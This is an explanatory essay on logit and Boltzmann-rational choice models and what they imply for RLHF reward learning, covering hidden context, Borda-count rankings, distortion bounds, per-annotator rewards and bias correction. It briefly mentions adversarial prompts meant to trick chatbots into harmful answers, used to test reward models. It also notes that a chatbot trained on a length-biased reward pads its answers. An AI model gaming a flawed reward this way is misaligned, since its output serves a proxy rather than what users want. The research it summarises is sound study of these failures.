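When people differ in how strongly they prefer one option to another, a logit model can rank the options differently from their average values. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by 1 unit, 30% prefer B by 10 units, and everyone always chooses the option they prefer, so 70% of the pooled choices are A. A single logit fitted to these data gives A an advantage of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. But the average value of A minus that of B is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10, or −2.3, so B has the higher average value even though the model ranks A first.

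No amount of data would expose the error, because the fitted model reproduces the 70% exactly. The sign of the estimated difference in average value comes from the assumption that the shocks are independent Gumbel draws. The difference between two such shocks is symmetric around zero, so its mean and median are equal, and any option chosen more than half the time must have the higher average value under the model. In this population, the median person prefers A by 1, but the mean preference for A is −2.3. Deviations from that mean are +3.3 for 70% of people and −7.7 for the rest. An analyst who used this skewed distribution for the shocks would fit the 70% just as well and conclude that B's average value is higher by 2.3.

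Replacing the Gumbel with a more flexible distribution does not necessarily help. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* leaves the distribution of the shocks unknown but still uses the same one for every pair of options. If the order of presentation makes no difference, this assumption is enough to rank an option chosen 70% of the time above its alternative. That ranking can be wrong only if the distribution of tastes differs between options, as it does when a few people care intensely about one of them.

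Noise in individual choices can improve the answer. If each person in the example has their own Gumbel shocks with σ = 1, the 70% choose A only 73% of the time, because they hardly care, while the 30% still almost always choose B. The pooled share of A drops to 51%. With σ = 2 it drops to 44%, and the single logit favours B. When people choose with some randomness, the variation in their choices shows how little is at stake for them, and that information is lost when everyone chooses perfectly.

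### Borda count in human feedback

The same arithmetic applies to training chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer fits one reward to all the comparisons using the two-option logit formula, which this literature calls the Bradley–Terry model. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with a high reward.

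In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects annotators' answers but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include an annotator's identity, a fact that only the annotator can see, a difference in the instructions annotators received, and a lapse of judgement. The definition covers the unobserved-state, taste and error readings, and the paper's theorems hold whichever reading applies.

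They illustrate it with an imaginary college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose information they need to pay for college.

In their main theorem, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the single fitted reward ranks options by their Borda counts. An option's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the probability that the option wins a comparison, averaged over the possible opponents. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any value to any option.

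When the logit model fits best, no small change in an option's reward makes the data more probable. This happens when each option's average win rate in the model equals its average win rate in the data. (The theorem also allows for a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees a solution.) An option with a higher reward has a higher average win rate in the model, so ranking options by reward gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate in the data.

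An option's Borda count depends on which other options are on offer. Suppose 70% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 30% rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 70% of its comparisons. Answer B wins 30% against A and 100% against C, or 65% on average, so A gets the higher reward. Now add an answer D that everyone ranks just below C. The average for A stays at 70%, but the average for B rises to 77%, so B overtakes A even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B and everyone ranks D below B.

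Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the fitted rewards rank the options by average utility if individual deviations from each option's average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, and if close contests are possible. The Pell Grant story violates this condition because the students' opinions on the grant are much more spread out than their opinions on other content.

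Without such a condition, their impossibility theorem shows that no deterministic procedure can succeed in every case when it sees unlimited comparisons from unidentified people, each of whom always picks the option they value more. If the minority in the 70/30 population preferred B by 2 instead of 10, A would have the higher average utility, by 0.1, but every comparison would come out as before. The procedure would therefore give the same result in both cases. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without first fitting a separate reward.

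### A third option

Asking annotators a different question can recover some of the missing information. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the weights vary over the population and that choices follow the mixed logit formula. Even with infinitely many annotators, if each answers only once, two-way comparisons cannot determine the distribution of the weights.

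Their proof uses a population in which half the people have weights w and the other half have the opposite weights, −w. If the first half picks an answer with probability p, the second half picks it with probability 1 − p, so every comparison splits 50/50, as it would in a population with no preferences.

We can tell these populations apart by having annotators choose among three answers. Suppose the answers differ only in their level of detail, with scores of 0, 1 and 2, and that half the annotators give detail a weight of 2 and half a weight of −2. Those who like detail choose the most detailed answer 87% of the time, the middle one 12% and the least detailed 2%. Those who dislike it have the reverse pattern. Pooled, each extreme gets 44% and the middle answer 12%. If nobody cared about detail, each answer would get 33%, so the middle answer's low share shows that the annotators have opposing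 tastes.

Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a theorem by Fox and co-authors (2012) for their general result. Under mild conditions, and with enough variation in the features, one choice per person among three options determines the whole distribution of weights, but not which group each annotator belongs to.

The three-way result does not conflict with the impossibility theorem, because Chidambaram and colleagues assume that people choose with logit noise. In their model, the strength of a preference shows in how consistently people act on it. If people always chose their favourite, their choices from a larger menu would reveal more about how they rank the options, but not whether the minority's preference for B was worth 2 units or 10. The result therefore depends on the noise having the assumed form.

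### The cost in average utility

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how much worse off people can be because a developer has only comparisons. They regard the fitted reward as that of a "mythical user". They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility that a developer who knew everyone's utilities could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, with both measured in the worst possible population for the method. A distortion of 1 would be perfect.

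In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each person answers by the logit formula with the same σ. Both options in a comparison are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the number of people grows without limit. If each person makes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(1/2σ) · (1 + exp(−1/σ)) / (1 − exp(−1/σ)).

The proof constructs a population in which comparison data don't reveal which option has the highest average utility. In this population, σ is 0.2, and 20% of people value a special option at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special option at 0 and all others at 0.1. The special option wins 99% of comparisons among the minority and 38% among the majority, which averages to 50%. The other options also tie with one another, so a developer sees a 50-50 split in every comparison and can only guess which option is special.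 The special option has an average utility of 0.20, which is 2.5 times the 0.08 of every other option. With many options, a guess will almost always miss it.

When each person makes several comparisons, a method might use patterns within a person's answers to find the special option. Gölz and colleagues extend the bound to this case only for methods, including RLHF, that do not favour an option that loses a majority vote against every other option.

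For RLHF without any other restriction on training, they prove an upper limit equal to the square of the bound above. The table gives the values of both formulas.

| σ | Distortion that no method can rule out | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 25 |

The problem grows as people choose more reliably, as in the 70/30 example. When the noise is large, the logit curve is close to a straight line over the range of utilities, and win rates behave almost like averages. When the noise is small, the curve flattens, and a preference of 1 counts for little more than a preference of 0.5. *The Sign Estimator* finds that the standard fit can overweight weak preferences and underweight strong ones.

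In practice, developers also limit how far training may move a chatbot from its starting behaviour. Under this limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in 1/σ when most comparisons involve an answer that the chatbot is hardly allowed to give. The fitted reward is then accurate for that answer but less accurate for the answers the chatbot can choose between. DPO has the same weakness in this model. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback avoids this weakness, and its distortion never exceeds the bound in the middle column. It trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other permitted policy.

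These are worst cases, which need not resemble any real group of annotators. The exponential result also requires the compared answers to differ greatly from the chatbot's initial answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match. They do prove that a reward can fit the comparisons as well as any single reward could and still be a poor guide to average utility.

### Finding hidden disagreement in real data

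Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether a reward model can at least detect that information is missing. Their method estimates a distribution of utilities for each answer instead of one number. From these distributions they calculate r², the share of the variation in utility that the answers' content explains. They attribute the rest to hidden context.

One test used a public collection of comparisons in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. When the model was trained on helpfulness comparisons alone, r² was 0.89, and with harmlessness comparisons alone it was 0.77. When it was trained on both without labels, r² fell to 0.53. A second version of the method gave lower figures but the same pattern. The method therefore detected a known difference between annotators without using labels, although some variation remained unexplained even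 in the unmixed data.

The researchers also used the estimated spread to guard against harmful answers. They collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving such answers, and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The ordinary model trained on the combined data made this mistake on 25% of the prompts. The researchers then scored each answer by the low end of its estimated distribution, so that an answer one group of annotators likes and another strongly dislikes gets a low score. The error rate dropped to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

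### Rewards for individuals

A developer who knows which answers came from the same annotator can estimate several rewards. Chidambaram and colleagues start with a guess at a small number of annotator types. They use all of each annotator's answers to calculate the probability that the annotator belongs to each type, as with the commuter seen on route B. They then retrain one language model per type, weighting each annotator's answers by the probability that the annotator belongs to that type, and repeat both steps until the types stabilize.

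Types are a crude description if tastes vary continuously. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) builds on work that represents each person's reward as a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions. A large group of annotators supplies the data for the shared functions, so a new person only has to give enough answers to estimate their weights. Freedman cites a 2025 study by Shenfeld and co-authors in which ten comparisons were enough. Her demonstration uses simulated annotators from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, so it shows how the procedure works but not how well it would predict real people's choices.

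Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict a person's weights from known facts such as age and education. With 20 facts about each person and 4,096 features of each answer, a model with a separate number for every combination has 81,920 parameters. If three patterns are enough to describe how the facts and features interact, the model needs only about 12,300. For a given amount of data, their bound on the loss of reward is proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, so the smaller model's bound is about 2.6 times lower. They also report smaller losses than existing methods on PersonalLLM, a benchmark of varied preferences.

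Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, want a model to infer a new person's reward from examples in its input, without retraining. They prove that with two-way choices alone, a simple one-layer version can remain wrong about some people however many examples it is given. Adding the time each person took to answer removes the problem in their analysis, because people decide faster when they care more. The proof covers only this simple version, though they describe the failure as a limit of two-way choices in general. An ordinary logit fitted to enough comparisons from a single person does recover that person's utilities, up to a constant, as Gölz and colleagues point out.

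### The danger of fitting noise

One objection to estimating a separate reward for each person is that the differences between the estimates may be due to chance. Suppose everyone in a population has the same reward and chooses A with 73% probability. An analyst who fits a separate logit to ten choices from each person will still find differences in taste. About 4% of people will choose A all ten times, which makes their estimated preference for A infinite. Another 7% will choose A exactly five times and appear indifferent, and 3% will choose A fewer than five times and appear to prefer B.

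The objection is decisive against separate fits to a few choices, but not against mixed logit, which estimates the spread of tastes over the whole population and treats each person's tastes as a draw from it. If the counts vary no more than chance would produce, the estimated spread is close to zero and the model assigns everyone nearly the same reward. Sharing a few reward functions has a similar effect, because ten answers then have to determine only a few numbers. An analyst can also set aside some of each person's choices and test whether the individual rewards predict them better than the common one does.

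This protection puts people with unusual tastes at a disadvantage. If, in the commuter example, only 1% prefer B by 4 units and the other 99% prefer A by 4, one trip along B raises the probability that the traveller prefers B to just 36%. Under the model, the traveller is still more likely to be someone who prefers A but took B on an odd morning. A second trip along B raises the probability to 97%. An annotator with a rare preference thus needs to give more evidence than one with a common preference. In Freedman's approach, the shared reward functions also stay fixed after the first round, so if a newcomer cares about something that none of them captures, the model cannot take it into account, however many questions the newcomer answers.

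### From many rewards to one decision

Knowing each person's reward does not determine what a single chatbot should do for everyone. In the 70/30 population, A wins a majority vote, but B has the higher average utility. Chidambaram and colleagues propose minimising the largest regret, where a group's regret is the reward it loses compared with its own best policy. If the chatbot gives answer A with probability p, the majority loses 1 − p and the minority loses 10p. Ignoring a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the larger of these losses is smallest when p is 1/11. Freedman instead has a jury of individual reward models vote, and argues that an explicit rule is easier to inspect and change than the Borda count implicit in a pooled fit.

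Average utility and regret both require one person's unit of utility to equal another's. Mixed logit usually does this by giving everyone's remaining shock the same scale, so a preference of 10 means ten times the ordinary fluctuation in that person's choices. If some annotators make fewer mistakes than others, the model will overstate the strength of their preferences relative to others' and give them more influence over the result.

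## The shock as decision error

Under the error interpretation, the shock is a mistake that affects the agent's choice but adds nothing to the payoff. Route A is worth 1 unit every morning and route B is worth 0, but on about 27% of mornings the driver takes B through haste or inattention. The driver therefore averages 0.731 units, whereas someone who never made this mistake would average 1.

Machine learning researchers later interpreted the randomness in the logit formula as error, though Luce's 1959 derivation did not require anyone to be mistaken. They call an agent who follows the formula Boltzmann-rational, after a formula in physics with the same exponential form. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard model of human decision-making. It cites Jeon, Milli and Dragan's *Reward-Rational (Implicit)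 Choice* (2020), which offers the model as a unifying formalism for reward learning.

The model is popular partly because it lets an analyst learn from imperfect behaviour. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, the analyst assigns a probability to each possible reward function and updates it after every choice. Suppose the analyst thinks the driver is equally likely to prefer A by 1 unit or B by 1 unit. The driver takes A twice, then B. A driver who never erred would not have made these three choices under either hypothesis. With σ at 1, each trip along A multiplies the odds that the driver prefers A by about 2.7, and each trip along B divides them by the same number. After the three trips, the probability that the driver prefers A is 73%.

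### Fewer mistakes when more is at stake

The case for error is strongest where the analyst can see everything the agent sees. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports an experiment in which ten people played Lunar Lander, a computer game where the player fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. When the pad was off to one side, players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough across. The researchers knew the full state of the game, so hidden information can't explain the crashes, and it is implausible that the players briefly preferred to crash.

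Boltzmann rationality also fits the common observation that people take more care over important choices. In the two-option logit formula, the probability of choosing the worse option falls quickly as the difference in utility between the options grows. The table uses σ = 1.

| Value of the better option minus the worse | Probability of a mistake | Average loss per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.19 |
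| 1 | 27% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.0005 |

Mistakes are common only when they cause small losses. However large the gap in value between the two options, the average loss per choice never exceeds about 0.28σ. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) illustrate the same effect in *Human irrationality*, using a small grid with two prizes. When they raise both prizes from 1 to 4, a simulated Boltzmann-rational person moves more like a perfectly rational one, because the differences between action values grow with the prizes.

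As in the 70/30 population, the analyst can also use these graded mistakes to infer how much an option matters, which would be impossible if choices were perfect. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems a Boltzmann-rational agent's choice probabilities identify the reward completely, while a perfect agent's provide no information about it. The analyst therefore learns how strongly someone prefers A entirely from the mistakes, and the inference is only as good as the analyst's model of them.

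### The reward as error-free choice

If the shock is decision error, the systematic reward is the whole payoff, and the action with the highest action value is the one the person would take if they made no mistakes. Horter and colleagues explicitly assume that people have true preferences which bias can hide, and they want to recover what a person would express without that bias.

Whether the shock is hidden information or error makes a large difference in Zurcher's case. When the model gives an engine a 1% chance of replacement, keeping it is worth about $3,800 more than replacing it, before counting the shock. Each time Zurcher replaced such an engine, he was right if the shock is hidden information, but wasted about $3,800 if it is error.

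Reading the shock as error lets an analyst claim to know better than the agent, which the unobserved-state reading never does. This suits a researcher who wants a machine to land the spacecraft the way the player was trying to land it. It suits Zurcher's decisions less well, because he could hear the engine and so had information that Rust lacked.

### One number for competence and intensity

Suppose two annotators compare the same two chatbot answers many times, without remembering their earlier choices. One chooses the first answer 90% of the time and the other chooses it 60% of the time. Their log odds of choosing it are 2.20 and 0.41, a ratio of 5.4.

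The percentages cannot show whether the first annotator is 5.4 times as reliable or cares 5.4 times as much about the difference, as with the two drivers who took A on 73% and 88% of mornings. Any combination whose product is 5.4 also fits, such as twice the reliability and 2.7 times the concern.

A developer would treat the annotators differently in the two cases. If they differ in reliability, both want the same thing, but the second makes more errors in reporting it. Statistical information about a gap rises with the square of the rationality coefficient, so when the options are close, one verdict from the first annotator is as informative as about 29 from the second. If they differ in how much they care, the second annotator's verdicts accurately report a weak preference, and the developer has no reason to discount them.

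The second annotator may also have no preference, in which case the choice is not an error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider people who have to choose between options they cannot compare, such as a blunt, accurate answer and a kind, vague one. Such a person may pick at random, and so may choose differently when the same pair comes up again. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this person will look boundedly rational to a machine that assumes everyone can rank every pair. Letting annotators answer "I can't compare these" would remove the confusion, but the usual procedure forces a choice.

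### Separate scales for separate annotators

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate reliability and reward together. In their model, an annotator with recorded characteristics x, such as age or education, prefers answer 1 to answer 0 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−k(x) · [r(1) − r(0)])),

where k(x) is the annotator's rationality coefficient, 1/σ. Liu and colleagues note that some earlier work treated each annotator's expertise as known. They instead estimate k(x) from the comparisons, by improving the estimate of the reward while holding k(x) fixed, then improving k(x) while holding the reward fixed, and repeating.

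Choices still determine only the product of k(x) and the reward gap, so Liu and colleagues assume that k(x) contains a known part that is not zero everywhere. Suppose that part is 1 and only the first annotator has an additional term, an expert's bonus of unknown size. The reward gap then equals the second annotator's log odds, 0.41, and the first annotator's coefficient is 5.4. If the known part were 2 instead, the gap would be half as large and both coefficients twice as large, so the assumption only sets the unit of measurement.

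Liu and colleagues can separate competence from intensity because they assume that all annotators share one reward function. If nobody cares more than anyone else, every difference in consistency must come from reliability. They contrast their approach with work that gives each annotator a separate reward, where the same 90% and 60% would appear as a difference in preference.

Further comparisons can test the shared-reward assumption. If only reliability differs, the first annotator's log odds must be 5.4 times the second's on every pair. Where the first chooses an answer 80% of the time, the second should choose it 56% of the time. If the second also chooses it 80% of the time, they must differ in more than reliability. But if the ratio is 5.4 on every pair, the second annotator may be less reliable throughout or may care less about everything, and the comparisons cannot show which.

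The model also allows k(x) to be negative, which describes an annotator who tends to choose the worse answer. Liu and colleagues give adversarial labels as an example. But in a population that disagrees, a negative coefficient could equally describe someone with a minority taste. In the mixed-logit example, 26% of commuters prefer B by 4 units. If their characteristics distinguish them from the other commuters, a model with one shared reward would treat them as people who prefer A but consistently choose B.

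### Wrong assumptions about how much people err

Assuming the wrong σ for everyone usually does little harm, because the order and ratios of the estimated rewards do not depend on it. The Bayesian analyst above is an exception, because the two hypotheses fixed the size of the gap in advance. If σ were one third, each trip would have multiplied or divided the odds by 20, and the same three trips would have made the analyst 95% sure instead of 73%.

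Differences in annotators' reliability don't change the ranking if everyone shares the same reward and every pair goes to the same mix of annotators. Even a careless annotator then picks the better answer more than half the time, so the better answer gets the majority in every pair. But the ranking can be wrong if careful and careless annotators judge different pairs. Suppose a careful annotator chooses answer C over answer B 90% of the time, and a careless one chooses answer A over B 60% of the time. A logit with one σ for both puts C above A by 1.79. If the careless annotator is one sixth as reliable as the careful one, A is better than B by 2.43 and C is better than B by 2.20, so A should rank first.

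Mistakes are a more serious problem when their rate does not depend on the stakes. For example, a driver might always know the better route but be so distracted on 10% of mornings that they choose at random. This driver takes the better route 95% of the time, whether it saves one minute or thirty. The analyst sees log odds of 2.94 in both cases and concludes that saving one minute is worth as much as saving thirty. The analyst can still tell which route in each pair is better, but the estimated utility differences are meaningless, and so is any value of time in euros calculated from them.

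### Errors that lean one way

The main objection to reading the shock as error is that real mistakes are not random. Human biases can lead people to choose the worse of two options more often than the better one. A Gumbel shock can make choices less consistent, but it cannot produce this pattern because it has the same distribution for each option.

Horter and colleagues give the example of the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. People read that Linda studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. An analyst who fits a logit to these answers will conclude that people value the wrong answer more than the right one.

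Such a bias goes straight into the estimated reward. Suppose annotators overrate an answer by half a unit for each extra paragraph. Their choices follow the logit formula with action values that include the half unit, so the analyst estimates a reward for length. A chatbot trained on that reward will pad its answers. More annotators with the same bias would only make the estimate more precise. (Whether any analyst can separate a bias from a preference using behaviour alone is a larger question, to which the general answer is no.)

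Systematic errors can mislead an analyst even in the setting that most favours reading the shock as error. The Lunar Lander players misjudged gravity in the same direction, so their crashes were not scattered randomly around the pad. An analyst who assumed skilled play with random slips would infer that the pad was nearer the middle than it was.

Researchers have responded by trying to learn how people err. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues list Laidlaw and Dragan's *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) among studies in which explicitly learning how a person's behavior is suboptimal can improve the reward inferred from it.

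### Lowering the coefficient where bias is likely

Horter and colleagues keep the Boltzmann model but give every comparison its own rationality coefficient. A language model acts as a judge and estimates D, the probability that a choice reflects a cognitive bias. The coefficient for that comparison is

1/σ = 1 / (1 + exp(−h · (t − D))),

where t is a threshold and h controls how sharply the coefficient falls around it. With h at 10 and t at 0.5, a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets a coefficient of 0.95, and one with an 80% probability gets 0.05. The judge assesses the chosen answer as well as the question. A statistician who gets the Linda problem right therefore keeps nearly full weight, although the question itself invites a mistake.

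The larger of two experiments used a public collection of about 29,000 test questions covering 29 biases. The researchers turned each question into a choice between a correct answer and a biased one. They simulated biased annotators by marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They then trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model, and measured how often the language model gave the correct answer. Before training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

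| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers with a fixed coefficient | Correct answers with an adjusted coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Horter and colleagues also tried fixed coefficients of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which did no better than 1. The logit formula explains why. If the biased answer wins three comparisons out of four, the best-fitting reward puts it ahead by log 3 divided by the coefficient. The coefficient therefore affects the size of the lead but not which answer is ahead, and further training for reward favours the answer that is ahead.

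Adjusting the coefficient can reverse the order. The correct answer comes out ahead if its comparisons have more than three times the coefficient of the biased ones, which can be shown by setting the gap to zero and checking which way the fit improves. With five biased labels for each correct one, the correct answer's comparisons need more than five times the coefficient. This threshold fits the all-or-nothing pattern in the results. For the 21 types of bias on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four on which the judge was right less than 55% of the time, it rose by at most 1 point.

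The smaller experiment used 205 questions, with 21 in the test set. The adjusted model was right 49.2% of the time, and the fixed models about 9–10%. The adjusted model also beat the untrained model by 8.3 points, but with so few questions this difference was not statistically significant.

The results are good evidence that a competent judge can keep a known bias out of a reward model. They are weaker evidence about human annotators, since the labels were simulated and every question had a correct answer. The improvement also came from the judge knowing which answers were biased. For a request with no correct answer, such as a poem, the judge would have no comparable standard, and lowering the coefficient could mean ignoring an unusual taste. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological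 research has found that people choose less rationally.

A low rationality coefficient also misdescribes a biased person. The simulated annotators chose the biased answer 75% of the time, which is fairly consistent. Setting the coefficient near zero treats their choices as nearly random, and so discards anything an analyst who knew the form of the bias could learn from them.

### What a Boltzmann-rational agent has to know

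*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) raises a different difficulty, which is that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational agent would have to estimate its reward or action values perfectly. To take the worse route on 27% of mornings when the gap is 1 and on 12% when it is 2, the driver has to respond to the exact gap. In a sequential problem, the gap includes everything that may follow. Zurcher would need to know the discounted cost of every future breakdown and still sometimes replace the wrong engine.

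One answer is that the agent makes the mistake when estimating the values. Suppose the driver does not know the true values of the routes, estimates each one and takes the route with the higher estimate. If the errors in the estimates are independent Gumbel draws with the same scale, the choices follow the logit formula exactly. These assumptions are still strong, because the estimates must be right on average, or wrong by the same amount for every option, and the driver must judge an unfamiliar road as accurately as a familiar one.

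People who are still learning violate these conditions. Suppose a driver new to town cannot tell the routes apart for the first 100 mornings and takes each half the time. The driver then learns the difference and takes A on 73% of the next 100. Overall, the driver takes A on about 62% of mornings, and an analyst who assumes a fixed policy estimates a gap of 0.47 instead of 1. If the second phase lasts 900 mornings, the estimate rises to 0.89.

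Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this recovery. If a learner chooses by the logit formula from estimates that improve quickly enough, an analyst can infer rewards from the logarithms of the choice frequencies, and the average error goes to zero as long as no option becomes too rare. The result does not hold for all learners. Someone who settles permanently on A may find it much better than the alternatives or find them all equally good. An analyst who knows only that a learner's average loss shrinks to zero can learn which action is best but not how the rest compare.

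### The cost of assuming the wrong kind of error

Chan and colleagues measured what happens when an analyst assumes Boltzmann rationality but the agent is irrational in some other way. They simulated the agents because researchers can't independently observe a real person's true reward. The agents included some that ignored the distant future, overestimated their control over random events, were too optimistic, or weighted losses more heavily than gains. The main tests used 20 randomly generated decision problems with 64 possible reward functions each.

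Analysts who assumed Boltzmann rationality sometimes reached conclusions that were worse than their starting probabilities. In one example, a short-sighted person in a grid walks to a small prize nearby because a larger one lies beyond the few steps they plan ahead. An analyst who assumes that the person considered both prizes concludes that the nearby one cannot be worth much less than the larger one. Each repetition makes the analyst surer of this, so more data makes the inference worse.

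In many cases, an analyst who knew that the agent was short-sighted but misjudged by how much still did much better than one who assumed random slips. The same was true when the agent planned a fixed number of steps ahead and the analyst assumed instead that it discounted the future too steeply.

A biased agent can be easier to learn from than a rational one, provided the analyst models the bias correctly. In a simulated merging task with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the analyst learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed. The analyst learned about as much from them, on average, as by narrowing four possibilities to two.

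Hong and colleagues show that a nearly correct model of the agent does not guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward. In their example, a person generally prefers low numbers between 0 and 1 but greatly overrates those in a very narrow interval, such as one around 0.9. Because the interval is so narrow, the person's choice probabilities hardly differ from those in the analyst's model. But if the only recorded choice falls in that interval, the analyst infers a preference for high numbers. Hong and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, a flaw of this kind exists for any record and any assumed model, however close the model has to be to the truth. They consider it unlikely in practice because the bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions.

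They also prove a more encouraging result for behaviour that responds smoothly to the reward. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make that action attractive again. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most

(2/c) × D,

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the model's, a measure that is zero when the two agree. The constant c is larger when choices respond more sharply to the reward.

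This guarantee can be loose. If the gap between the driver's two routes could be as large as 5 units, c is at most 0.0066, because at a gap of 5 the driver already takes A almost every time and a slightly larger gap barely changes how often. Suppose the true gap is 1, so the model predicts that the driver takes A on 73% of mornings, but the driver takes it on 75%. The bound then allows an error of about 0.5 in the estimated gap, while the actual error is 0.1.

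In their simulations, the error in the reward grew more slowly than the divergence between the models. This is consistent with the failures that Chan and colleagues found, because the model assumed there was not close to the true one. A short-sighted agent who always takes the nearby prize has very different choice probabilities from a far-sighted agent who usually walks past it.

Hong and colleagues also tested the result on the Lunar Lander players. They trained a program to imitate the ten people, then gave the analyst a series of models that combined near-optimal play with increasing shares of the imitation. The analyst inferred the landing pad's location more accurately as the share of imitation rose. In this test, every step moved the model directly toward the behaviour it had to match, and the analyst had only one number to infer. A researcher studying a new task would not know in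 advance which changes would bring the model closer to people's actual behaviour.

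## Noise as the analyst's caution or the cost of attention

An analyst can also reach the logit formula without a theory of why the driver sometimes takes route B. The analyst spreads out the probabilities to avoid assuming more than the data show, and the driver's reasons can be anything. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues took this approach in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to model the routes of real drivers from noisy records.

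### The most spread-out forecast

The idea comes from Jaynes. In 1957 he proposed that someone who knows only certain averages of a distribution should choose, from all the distributions with those averages, the one with the highest entropy.

Suppose a driver has three roads to work, which take 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and the analyst knows only that the trip takes 25 minutes on average. The driver may split the trips evenly between the two faster roads, or take the fastest road three times out of four and the slowest road otherwise. Infinitely many other splits also give 25 minutes. Let m(a) be the time that road a saves compared with the slowest, in tens of minutes, so the three roads score 2, 1 and 0 and the average is 1.5. The analyst looks for the probabilities p(a) that maximise entropy and satisfy

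Σ p(a) m(a) = 1.5.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to move the constraint into the objective. The analyst multiplies the gap between the two sides by a number θ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximises

H(p) + θ · (Σ p(a) m(a) − 1.5),

while keeping the probabilities summing to 1. At the maximum, log p(a) equals θ m(a) plus a constant that is the same for every road, so

p(a) = exp(θ m(a)) / Σ exp(θ m(b)).

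This is the logit formula with σ = 1 and with θ m(a) in place of the reward. Only θ = 0.83 gives an average of 25 minutes, and the three roads then get 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%. The entropy is 0.90, compared with 0.69 for the even split between the faster roads.

The multiplier is also the rate at which the highest possible entropy falls as the required average rises. When the average trip is near 25 minutes, cutting it by another minute lowers the highest possible entropy by about 0.083 units. Treating θ as the driver's reward for saving ten minutes is a further interpretation that the calculation doesn't require.

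### Sequences of decisions

*Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) extended the method to problems where information arrives over time. Gleave and Toyer (2022) derive it compactly in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The analyst describes each state and action by a list of features φ(s,a), such as minutes driven and tolls paid. Among all policies whose expected discounted feature totals match the record, the analyst picks the one with the highest causal entropy. Causal entropy is the discounted sum of the entropies of the agent's choices in the states the agent reaches.

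There is now one multiplier for each feature. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the same logit formula and soft values as in Rust's model, with the weighted sum θ · φ(s,a) in place of the systematic reward. To find the weights, a computer starts from a guess, solves for the soft values and compares the resulting policy's feature totals with those in the record. If the policy saves too little time, the computer raises the weight on time and repeats the calculation.

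Causal entropy differs from ordinary entropy when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a driver can take a safe road or a mountain pass that is open half the time, and the analyst has no data. Maximising the entropy of whole journeys gives each of the three possible journeys (safe road, open pass, closed pass) a probability of one third, so the driver chooses the pass with probability two thirds. Causal entropy counts only the driver's own choice, so maximising it gives the pass a probability of one half. An analyst who used the first measure and saw a driver take each road equally often would infer a dislike of the pass equal to log 2, or 0.69 units. Gleave and Toyer warn that ordinary entropy favours actions with uncertain, possibly risky outcomes, and recommend the causal version whenever chance affects what happens next.

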